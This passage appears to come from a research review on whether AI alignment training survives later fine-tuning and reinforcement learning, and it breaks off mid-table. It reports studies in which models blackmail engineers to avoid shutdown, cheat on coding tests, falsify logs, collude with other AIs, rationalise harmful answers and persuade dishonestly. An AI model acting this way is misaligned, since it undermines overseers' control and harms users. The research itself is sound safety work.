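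As in the two-weight example, the order matters because no alignment examples are left to correct the drift when the general examples come last.

It also matters who wrote the general answers. When Claude Sonnet answered the same instructions in place of Qwen3-32B, misconduct stayed near zero but science accuracy was only 39 per cent, compared with 72 with Qwen's own answers. (This was a single run.)

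Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, found the same when they taught new facts to three small models. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on five general tests by 28.1 points on average. When the models also trained to stay close to their own earlier answers to general instructions, the drop was 2.4 points, and they learned about as many facts. In a version of the method that allows a direct comparison, the drop was 3.1 points with the models' own answers and 7.5 with the answers supplied with the instructions.

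Most of the damage came from a new habit of answering briefly. The facts came with short answers, and after ordinary fine-tuning the models gave short answers to everything. Their typical reply to one set of instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, and they did badly on tasks that need a long answer. Their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed. Replaying instructions worked because it gave the models practice in the kind of situation where the habit did harm. Replaying text the models had written without any instruction protected them less, with a drop of 9.2 points.

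So replay mainly protects the material it repeats. A booster session goes over what the therapy taught, but the general examples contain nothing about the spec and instead exercise what the model could do before its alignment training. They are more like a job that a patient keeps doing during therapy to stay in practice. If the patient returns to work only after therapy ends, the old skills come back, but the work gives no practice in what the therapist taught.

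A true booster for a model would repeat the alignment examples during later training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes such a test with tiny simulated learners that had acquired a rule of conduct. Later training pushed them to break the rule. Learners that kept replaying the conduct examples broke it at most 0.01 per cent of the time, while learners without replay always broke it. Replay here is support that continues under opposing pressure, like the job that depended on clean drug tests, so the test doesn't show what happens when the replay stops.

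The benefit of general replay may outlast the replay itself. De la Fuente and Conmy report that a behaviour survived later unrelated training better if the alignment stage had included the model's own general answers, though they call these comparisons suggestive. The 2013 trial of extra therapy sessions had instead suggested that protection would end with the support. The difference may be because general examples help a model learn the target material properly in the first place. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing generic text into the fine-tuning of small models could make their use of the target data up to 1.87 times as efficient.

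### A difference that appears only later

Tests straight after alignment training would have given a developer little warning that one of Li and colleagues' two models would keep so much more of that training than the other. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found the same problem in a more controlled setting. They trained models with 135 million or 1 billion weights from scratch in three stages. In one version, the stages used general web text, then material about music, then material about chemistry. The music stage represents whatever a developer wants the model to keep, and the chemistry stage represents a customer's later training.

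For some of the models, Feng and colleagues also mixed part of the music material into the web text during the first stage, which they call early exposure. They then trained every model on music until it stopped improving. At that point the models predicted music text about equally well, regardless of how much early exposure they had had. After the chemistry training, models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music.

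Feng and colleagues tested whether the early-exposure models did better just because they had seen more music in total. They fixed the total at one pass through the material and varied only how they divided it between the stages. Saving all of it for the music stage gave the best result straight after that stage, but putting some of it in the first stage gave the best result after chemistry training. A developer who chose a split by testing models straight after the music stage would therefore have picked one that did worse later.

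Feng and colleagues explain the result with a network simple enough to analyse. In a network with two layers, a feature of the data affects the output through two weights multiplied together:

output = *u* × *v* × *x*

If *u* and *v* are both zero, changing only one of them leaves the output at zero, so training changes neither and the network never learns the feature. Web text doesn't train features that matter only for music, so without early exposure to music these stay at zero. The music stage can then improve the model only by changing features that web text and chemistry also use, and the chemistry stage reverses those changes. With early exposure, the network learns the music features in the first stage and builds on them in the second. The chemistry stage never uses these features, so it doesn't change them.

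In the terms of the earlier two-weight example, early exposure gives the ability a weight of its own, at right angles to the next task. A little exposure can be enough. If a music feature has a strength of 50 in the music material, and the network learns only features stronger than 0.5, then mixing in 2 per cent of music gives the feature an effective strength of 1. (These numbers are invented.)

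Something similar may have protected the midtrained model, which was trained on the ideas in the spec before the example conversations. This would also partly answer the worry that the midtrained model lasted better only because it had more training, since timing mattered even when the total was fixed. But the parallel is loose, because early exposure moves some of the same training material to an earlier stage, while Li and colleagues wrote new documents about the spec and used them after pretraining. Feng and colleagues also measured how well small models predict text, mostly about music and chemistry, not how a large model behaves when someone plans to replace it.

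### What midtraining does not protect against

Midtraining offers much less protection when some of the other training material contradicts it. Baines and colleagues repeated Li's alignment fine-tune but reversed some of the answers so that they went against the spec. In midtrained versions of Qwen3-32B, misconduct rose gradually and reached the original model's rate when 80 per cent of the answers were reversed. A related model, Qwen2.5-32B, was far more sensitive. With midtraining, its misconduct rose from 6 to 31 per cent when only 2 per cent of the answers were reversed, and returned to its original rate of 67 per cent when 20 per cent were reversed. Midtraining still helped, because without it the model's misconduct was already at 65 per cent with 2 per cent of the answers reversed.

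In another of their experiments, models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. Midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents taught a model to follow a charter of fair rules. After fine-tuning on cases where the fair crew was also the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time when the fair crew cost more. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter, this fell to 13 per cent. The model could still explain the charter and still endorsed it when asked.

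These experiments included the contrary examples in the fine-tune, not in a later stage, so they do not test wash-out. A developer who relies on midtraining to make a behaviour last would still need to check later data for stray contrary examples, like the refusals in the study by Glass and colleagues.

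## Documents about well-behaved AI, followed by training that does not reward it

The midtrained model that kept most of its good conduct had also been fine-tuned on demonstrations of that conduct. A simpler approach uses documents alone. A language model trained mainly on text about treacherous AI may predict treachery when a prompt identifies it as an AI, so developers could add many documents in which AI systems behave well. In early 2026 two groups tested this with the same collection of documents. One found a large effect that mostly persisted through later training, and the other found little effect except on questions that closely resembled the documents.

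### The effect before any later training

In the first experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a temptation and acts well. For another, the same share showed an AI acting badly. A baseline model was trained without synthetic documents.

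The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. On the main set of questions, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good documents and 51 per cent for the model with bad documents.

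These documents closely resembled the test. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. They wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which were drawn from textbooks. The good documents still cut the rate on those questions from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But the textbook questions had the same two-choice format as the rest and covered similar dangers. Stories that added friendly AI companions to classic novels helped far less, which suggests that the documents have to resemble the test fairly closely.

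### How much survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, first supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations and then training to prefer the better of two answers. The safety examples in the training data mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, not the deception and power-seeking in the test, so post-training gave the tested behaviour some support at most.

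When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the baseline. The gap was narrower than in the earlier test because the baseline had improved from 45 per cent, while the other model stayed at 9. Some of that improvement may reflect the new prompt rather than catch-up, since the earlier test had not asked for good conduct. A plainer prompt, which says only that the model is an AI assistant, allows a fairer comparison. With that prompt, the rates were 12 per cent and 41 per cent, so about 80 per cent of the original gap survived.

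Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end. These are the misalignment rates on the main set of questions, with the plainer prompt after post-training:

| Timing of the good documents | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 41% | – |
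| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 12% | 81% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 20% | 54% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 14% | 61% |

The model that did best before post-training did not do best afterwards, and Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with their music and chemistry texts. In this experiment, however, the model that saw documents throughout had also read 11 times as many of them. The two late versions read equal amounts, and the later one did better both before and after post-training. The experiment therefore does not clearly support the idea that early exposure itself makes a behaviour last.

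Tice and colleagues then trained their models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them, regardless of the models' pretraining data. The researchers therefore report no sign of elasticity, which would have moved the rates back towards their pretrained levels.

This is a weak test for the model with good documents, because its pretrained behaviour was already good and a return from 12 per cent to 9 would be hard to notice. The model with bad documents provides a better test, since post-training had moved it from 51 per cent to 27. The extra training also contained little that was new, because post-training had already used the same multiple-choice data and a lot of Python, and practising a familiar task changes a model less than learning an unfamiliar one.

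The documents about well-behaved AI did not, however, consistently protect the models against opposing training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, every model began to give misaligned answers on other subjects too.

### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 test on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of Tice's good documents and another on as many tokens of the bad ones, and left the third unchanged. The researchers then trained all three to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. This later training had no safety component, so any difference in behavior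 should come from the documents.

On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the good-document model best and the bad-document model worst. The differences were smaller than in Tice's experiment, partly because all three models already chose the aligned action much more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in chat. OpenAI used seven chat tests, including whether the model deceived users in situations from real ChatGPT conversations and whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The good-document and bad-document models scored similarly on five of the seven. The good-document model did better on blackmail, and the bad-document model did better on hard dilemmas about human well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the model trained without the documents.

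In agentic tests, where a model carries out a task in several steps, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Some of these tests gave the model a chance to break rules secretly. Others set coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The good-document model did best on tests of whether a model would falsify logs or collude with another AI, but worst on a test of checking long documents.

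OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made the subject of alignment more prominent, which helped the model learn good conduct during reinforcement learning. Comparing the two document-trained models can test this, because their documents covered the same subject and differed only in the conduct they showed.

The same comparison makes Tice's result look less durable. The models trained throughout on good and on bad documents were 42 points apart before post-training and 14 points apart afterwards (12.4 per cent for good documents, 26.8 for bad), so about a third of the difference survived. The bad-document model ended well below the baseline's 41 per cent. Some of the lasting benefit may therefore come from reading about the subject at all, however the AI in the documents behaves. The behaviour described still mattered, because models that read the bad documents late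 in training stayed slightly worse than the baseline, at about 47 per cent.

### Fadeout and failure to generalise

If a developer finds no difference on an agentic test after reinforcement learning, the effect of the documents on the model's conduct as an agent may have faded, or it may never have existed. If the documents only ever changed the model's answers to two-choice questions, they failed to generalise, meaning that what the model learned did not carry over to a different situation.

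An invented example shows why the final scores cannot settle the matter. The figures are rates of misconduct on one agentic test:

| Explanation | Before RL: no documents | Before RL: good documents | After RL: no documents | After RL: good documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadeout through loss | 40% | 15% | 40% | 39% |
| Fadeout through catch-up | 40% | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| Failure to generalise | 40% | 39% | 40% | 39% |

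The models end one point apart in every row. To distinguish the explanations, researchers need to test both models before and after reinforcement learning, on the same agentic task and on a second task that closely resembles the documents. If the models still differ on the second task but never differed on the agentic one, the documents' effect did not generalise. If they differed on both tasks before reinforcement learning and the difference shrank on both, the effect faded.

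A model that has only been pretrained can rarely hold a conversation or use tools, so a poor score may reflect a lack of skill. Researchers could first give every version the same brief training in following instructions, then take the first measurement. They would also need to test the models before this training, using simpler questions, because the training could remove some of the effect.

OpenAI tracked scores during reinforcement learning. On the close questions, the scores of the good-document model and the model without documents stayed level or fell slightly, and a clear difference between the three models remained at the end. Reinforcement learning therefore probably did not erase everything the documents taught. Failure to generalise is a better explanation for the agentic results, although these scores would not show any loss during the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

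Part of the chat results may be explained by the model trained without the documents catching up. Scores on nearly all the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, and the document-trained models' lead was most visible early on. If the other model was learning the same conduct a little later, the effect of the documents had generalised to chat but soon stopped making much difference.

In experiments by Baines and colleagues set in an invented shipping world, midtraining documents described seven rules, and fine-tuning then demonstrated only five. One model followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained without the documents. A second model followed them 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent without the documents. The documents led both models to follow the undemonstrated rules more often, but not reliably.

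That test took place only after the fine-tune, so it could not show whether the models had followed the two missing rules more often before it. To measure this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they midtrained models on an imaginary version of the programming language Python with eight unusual rules, then fine-tuned them on examples that used only four. During the fine-tune, the models followed the other four less and less. The models lost something they had already learned, but the training may not have been neutral, because examples that never use a rule may teach a model that the rule doesn't apply.

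Baines and colleagues also replaced the shipping fine-tune with reinforcement learning on cases where the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the reward favoured neither motive. Before this training, a model that reasoned in writing was moderately more inclined to follow the charter than its comparison model, and afterwards it was slightly less so. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew.

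### Why the two experiments came out differently

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | Size of o4-mini |
| Amount of documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion in the late versions | About 0.34 billion tokens |
| Stage | Throughout, or late | After pretraining |
| General text alongside the documents | Yes | No |
| Later training | Conversations and preferences, with some safety examples | Reasoning, with no safety examples |
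| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, chat and agentic tests |

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's agentic result is that the agentic tests differed too much from the documents. The model, the documents and the later training were the same for every test, yet the difference was clear on questions similar to the documents and absent from the agentic average. Tice and colleagues did not run agentic tests because their small models could not handle them. Those models might have shown the same pattern.

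Distance cannot explain why OpenAI found a smaller effect on Tice's own questions. A low dose may have contributed, as OpenAI acknowledges, but Tice's late versions used a dose only about 50% larger and changed their models' answers dramatically. The dose may have mattered more in a model whose behavior was already more firmly established by pretraining. OpenAI's models also reasoned before answering, which can lead a model to a different answer from the one it would have given immediately.

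A later joint study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), counts against the idea that 340 million tokens is too little for a capable model. The team included Tice and Tomek Korbak, who led the OpenAI work. They midtrained a model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of documents about an invented word. In the documents, an AI may behave badly when this word appears in its instructions, but behaves well otherwise.

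The researchers then trained the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the word. Next, they trained it to give harmful advice, with the word in its instructions each time. When they removed the word, the model gave harmful advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had never read the documents. So the association had survived the neutral training and still affected what the model learned next.

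The method was not reliable, though. The result did not carry over well to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights from the same family. Instructions resembling those used in the harmful training could also bring back the bad conduct without the special word. A plain instruction to give harmful advice, used during that training and then removed, worked at least as well without any midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues changed which lessons a model carried over to new situations, which is a different aim from making good conduct last by itself.

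### Compassion for animals

A smaller experiment shows clear fadeout on a test that had first shown a large effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on a few thousand documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both then received ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals. The scores come from 26 questions on animal welfare, which another AI model graded:

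| Unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The first 2,500 examples removed 83 per cent of the difference between the two models, almost entirely because the document-trained model got worse. The other model then improved by 10 points, which removed most of the remaining difference. The experiment therefore shows both kinds of fadeout, first loss and then catch-up.

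The comparison model had also learned about compassion, so these figures do not give a retention ratio against an untreated copy. The unrelated examples were not quite neutral either, since they eventually raised the comparison model's score. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the comparison model's original questions and answers differed in form from the later ones. The two training sets also differed in size, with about 5.1 million tokens on compassion in the documents and about 0.2 million in the compassionate answers.

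In a separate, more encouraging comparison, models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. This difference survived later fine-tuning.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training to explain why Tice's effect lasted better. They added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before that stage. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tried a model without instruction training, and supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion. The amount of material is at least as plausible a cause, since Tice's main model was trained on about a thousand times as many tokens of good documents.

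### What reinforcement learning might preserve

Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, where Tice works, has since become more cautious about the method. It writes that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when models go through the post-training that companies use, and that replications have already shown models losing alignment. It is mainly concerned that long reinforcement learning may reward bad conduct, which would train against alignment rather than just stop supporting it.

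The group still expects a model's starting point to matter, and Geodesic Research's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explains how it could. In the simplest version, a model chooses between a few responses. Each has a score, and a higher score makes the response more likely. A step of reinforcement learning changes the scores as follows:

change in score = learning rate × probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

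Suppose a model completes a task honestly 30 per cent of the time, completes it by a questionable method 10 per cent of the time, and fails otherwise. Success by either method earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. With a learning rate of 1, the honest method's score rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, and the questionable method's rises by 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. The honest method goes from three times as likely as the questionable one to about 3.4 times as likely, although both earned the same reward.

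In this model, reinforcement learning that favours neither version of a behaviour strengthens whichever was already more common. This is the reverse of fadeout, and it would make documents about well-behaved AI valuable if they made good conduct more common than bad before reinforcement learning began. But that advantage does not last when bad conduct is rewarded more often. If honest work succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and cheating is always rewarded, enough training will make cheating dominate.

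The shipping experiment fits this account poorly. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, models with and without the charter documents ended only 8 points apart, and both favoured the cheaper crew. Supervised fine-tuning on cases that fitted both motives had left a gap of 34 points. The result could still fit the toy model if the charter had little influence on answers given without written reasoning before reinforcement learning began, but the researchers would need to measure that influence to find out.

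Geodesic Research proposes an experiment in which researchers would first teach a model a harmless habit, such as calling programming errors "goblins" in its reasoning, and vary how often the habit appeared in the examples. They would then run reinforcement learning that ignored the habit and check how much of it remained. In another version, the habit would appear only on a task that the reinforcement learning never used. That version is more relevant to how models behave in rare, dangerous situations, since training on mathematics and code gives a model few chances to practise behaving well in them.

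## Alignment that lasted through later reinforcement learning

In the wash-out test, ordinary supervised fine-tuning undid most of the effect of an alignment fine-tune. Commercial models also go through long reinforcement learning, and several groups report that good conduct lasts through it. But in the best-known of these experiments, the reinforcement learning kept rewarding good conduct, so these results don't show whether it lasts once that support ends.

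### Anthropic's constitution documents

In tests set in invented companies, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's short account of the research, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a rate as high as 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. For the first experiment, described in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent the blackmail without resembling the tests.

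One method used documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts and papers discussing the constitution, and stories in which an AI acts well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents, followed by some general chat examples, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

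To see whether such gains last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

| Constitution documents | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No | General chat and agentic tasks, mostly harmless uses such as mathematics and coding |
| Yes | The same general tasks |
| Yes | High-quality examples of harmless conduct |
| Yes | High-quality answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

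All four versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. During that training, the researchers tested them on scenarios like the blackmail one, measured how well their answers matched the constitution, and ran a broader automated search for misconduct. The versions that began better aligned stayed ahead on all three measures. According to Anthropic, they kept their lead in actively admirable conduct as well as in avoiding bad conduct.

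But this reinforcement learning used tasks that reward harmlessness, which Kutasov and colleagues chose because they seemed the most likely to reduce misconduct. The experiment is therefore a good test of catch-up. If every version had learned to behave well from the rewards, the early lead would have disappeared, as it does when all children learn to count in kindergarten. Nobody withdrew the support, so the experiment is a poor test of loss.

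The model without the documents may have had little chance to catch up. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a small Claude model, misconduct in these scenarios fell only slightly and soon leveled off.

Keeping a lead is also compatible with a good deal of fadeout, since a gap can shrink a long way without closing.

Kutasov and colleagues make the stronger claim that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects. In the equation for schools, that would be a positive *d*, meaning that the later environment did more for those who had the early programme. The preschool mathematics trials found no sign of this. Such an interaction is easier to check in a model, because a model doesn't change unless someone trains it. Its score before reinforcement learning is therefore the score it would have had without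 it, and *d* is how much the gap between models with and without the document training grows during the run.

If the claim is right, this comes closer than anything else in the report's evidence to a sustaining environment that works. It would not extend to every kind of later training. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

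### Where safety training has gaps

Kutasov's team also asked where the blackmail came from. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, but they favor the explanation that safety training had gaps, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. In the blackmail test, it had an email account and faced a threat to its existence. According to this explanation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go, with an AI that turns on its makers.

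Several results support this. Misconduct was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests the model had learned good conduct partly as a trait of one character. But misconduct was still quite common under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI reduced misconduct, even though the later chat examples were unchanged. The model trained without constitution documents became somewhat better aligned during reinforcement learning, which should not have happened if the rewards were causing the misconduct.

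The researchers then tried to narrow the gap. They added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to safety tasks that had been plain conversations. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Models trained on a mixture that included these tasks improved faster on the misconduct scenarios, by a small but statistically significant amount.

This hypothesis resembles the elasticity claim of Ji and colleagues because both describe models returning to their pretrained behaviour. But elasticity concerns how later training affects a behaviour the model already has. A gap in safety training can leave pretrained behaviour in place without any later training, because the model never learned to behave well in that kind of situation. This is a failure to generalise, like the one that probably explains OpenAI's agentic results.

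A developer who measured persistence only with scenarios similar to those used in training would overestimate it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the blackmail test.

### Good conduct as a twentieth of the training

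Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, provided the support during reinforcement learning itself. They generated realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in fields from medicine to law. They rewarded one model for good conduct in these conversations, which made up 5 per cent of its reinforcement learning. The other 95 per cent was OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks. A comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing, but only on the standard mixture.

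With the small addition of conversations, the model scored 0.61 on new conversations of the same kind, against 0.41 for the comparison model. It also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users, and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

The effect seems to have depended on the reward. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not differ significantly from the comparison model on any of the ten tests they checked. This suggests that including relevant material in later training is not enough to preserve a behaviour if the reward does not depend on that behaviour.

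All these scores come from a model that was still receiving the rewards. To study persistence, the team first tried prompts that told the models to play a harmful character, such as a doctor who gives misleading guidance. The model trained on good conduct resisted these prompts better. But a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so this test provides little evidence about fadeout.

The more relevant test was opposing training, in which both models learned to give bad medical advice. The scores fell by these amounts:

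| Test | Model with no reinforcement learning | Model rewarded for good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Earlier reward for good conduct gave little protection on the two medical tests, which measure the behavior that training on bad medical advice directly targets. It made a much larger difference on the other three tests, where the damage comes from bad habits spreading beyond medicine. In Tice's experiment with documents about well-behaved AI, the effects of similar training on harmful advice had spread to other subjects in every model, but here the spread was limited. On general misalignment, the model rewarded for good conduct increased its lead over the other model by 0.28 during this training.

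The cause of the resistance is unclear. Jagadeesh and colleagues state in a summary of the work that the comparison model in this test had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so the two models differed in the whole standard mixture as well as in the rewards for good conduct. The researchers acknowledge that long reinforcement learning of any kind might fix a model's habits more firmly. The earlier comparisons had used a model trained only on the standard mixture. Giving that model the same bad medical advice would show how much of the protection came from the 5 per cent.

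### When the reward favours bad conduct

Other researchers applied the opposing pressure through reinforcement learning, with less encouraging results. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and be pro-American. They trained it thoroughly, using synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning, and then reinforcement learning in which another AI scored how well its answers followed the constitution.

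The researchers next rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of such requests before this training and to 82 per cent after 60 steps of it. Models that had learned the constitution changed more slowly, reaching 60 per cent after 60 steps, but by 120 steps they had almost caught up with the original.

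The rule against harm contributed little even to the slowing, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule resisted about as long.

In another version, the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts. The rate of harmful answers still reached 65 per cent after 120 steps. Rewarding the behaviour on some prompts therefore did not protect it on prompts where the reward opposed it. This makes it less likely that a small share of good-conduct tasks will counteract bad rewards elsewhere in a large training mixture.

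The constitution still affected how the models reasoned. Of their harmful answers, 92 per cent began with an argument that their rules didn't cover the request, for instance because a homemade knife was only a small weapon, compared with 34 per cent of the original model's. This fits the prediction drawn from Boston's preschools that a vanished effect would leave some trace, although a developer would not want this one.

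Some effects persisted on tasks that the opposing training did not cover. After the researchers rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks. Their preference for America often weakened, however. Neither kind of opposing reward was obviously related to America, so the weakening looks more like wash-out than like learning the opposite.

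Rewards can also discourage good conduct without explicitly penalizing it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model to change another model's beliefs. Some versions were first trained on demonstrations of honest persuasion, built from 200 cases. All versions then went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 921 other cases, with a reward based only on how far the listener's belief had moved. The benefit of the demonstrations faded quickly, and the model returned to distortion and pressure.

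A reward for persuasion alone can encourage dishonesty even if it doesn't penalize telling the truth, because the model gets more reward for fabricated claims if they persuade better. A developer can check supervised fine-tuning data for examples that oppose the earlier alignment training, but reinforcement learning data may contain none, because the model discovers during training that bad conduct is rewarded.

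### Which stage sets a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through the ordinary stages of training to see when the opinions they express change. They started from four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion weights and asked them 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

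Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions early and by a large amount. When one model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca hardly became more neutral but gave more supportive answers. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but both outcomes match the data, since 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

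The researchers then trained the models to prefer the better-rated of two answers. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and DPO and SimPO, which adjust the model directly from the pairs. In the standard datasets, the better and worse answers mostly took similar positions and differed in style, so this stage was close to neutral towards the opinions the models had just learned. That makes it more informative about fadeout than Anthropic's experiment.

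Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it changed the models' values little or not at all. Their own figures are less tidy. With one of the standard datasets, the probability of a neutral answer fell by these amounts:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Immigration | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Climate change | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The immigration figures appear to belong to the model whose neutrality had risen by 0.38. If so, it lost between a quarter and nearly half of that gain. Most of what it had learned from supervised fine-tuning remained, but the loss was too large to call minimal.

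The researchers made 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, to test whether this later stage could change opinions at all. PPO barely changed one model's support on immigration, whichever side they rewarded (0.00 and −0.02). DPO changed opinions substantially, by as much as 0.53 when they rewarded the side the model already leaned towards.

PPO probably kept the model's opinions stable because it subtracts a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. When the researchers weakened the penalty, opinions moved more. The penalty is a kind of continued support, because it holds the model near whatever behaviour it had before. It can also stop the model from learning what the new training rewards, and if the model learns nothing new, the experiment doesn't test whether old behaviour lasts.

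Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) examines the same question in commercial models. The researchers applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared these models with the finished products, which had also been through reinforcement learning and any other stages. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

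The two sets of models scored much the same throughout, which surprised the researchers. They infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together account for most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, but they don't extend the claim to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

This seems to conflict with the wash-out test, which Arthur Conmy also worked on. In Gemini, what supervised fine-tuning taught apparently survived all the later training. But the comparison does not show what the later stages rewarded. If they rewarded safety, the behaviour had support all along, and the scores could be the same as if it had lasted without any.

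One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that the company's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be ineffective. Another asked how the models had scored before supervised fine-tuning, since those scores are needed to tell how much of the behaviour the fine-tuning added.

If supervised fine-tuning does make these traits last, it makes bad ones last too. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that deleting the training examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The team examined traits including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in contrived tests.

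### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers in mathematics or working computer code comes closest to a real withdrawal of support. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used 1,418 harmful requests to test models before and after such training. Across six pooled comparisons, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. It rose by about 25 points in two models that had instead learned mathematics through supervised fine-tuning.

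The average of −3.2 is misleading as a measure of persistence. It is negative only because of two runs that started from a mathematics model with no instruction training, which gave harmful answers about 60 per cent of the time and had little good conduct to lose. Combining the published results for the models that had been taught to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests gives a different picture:

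| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
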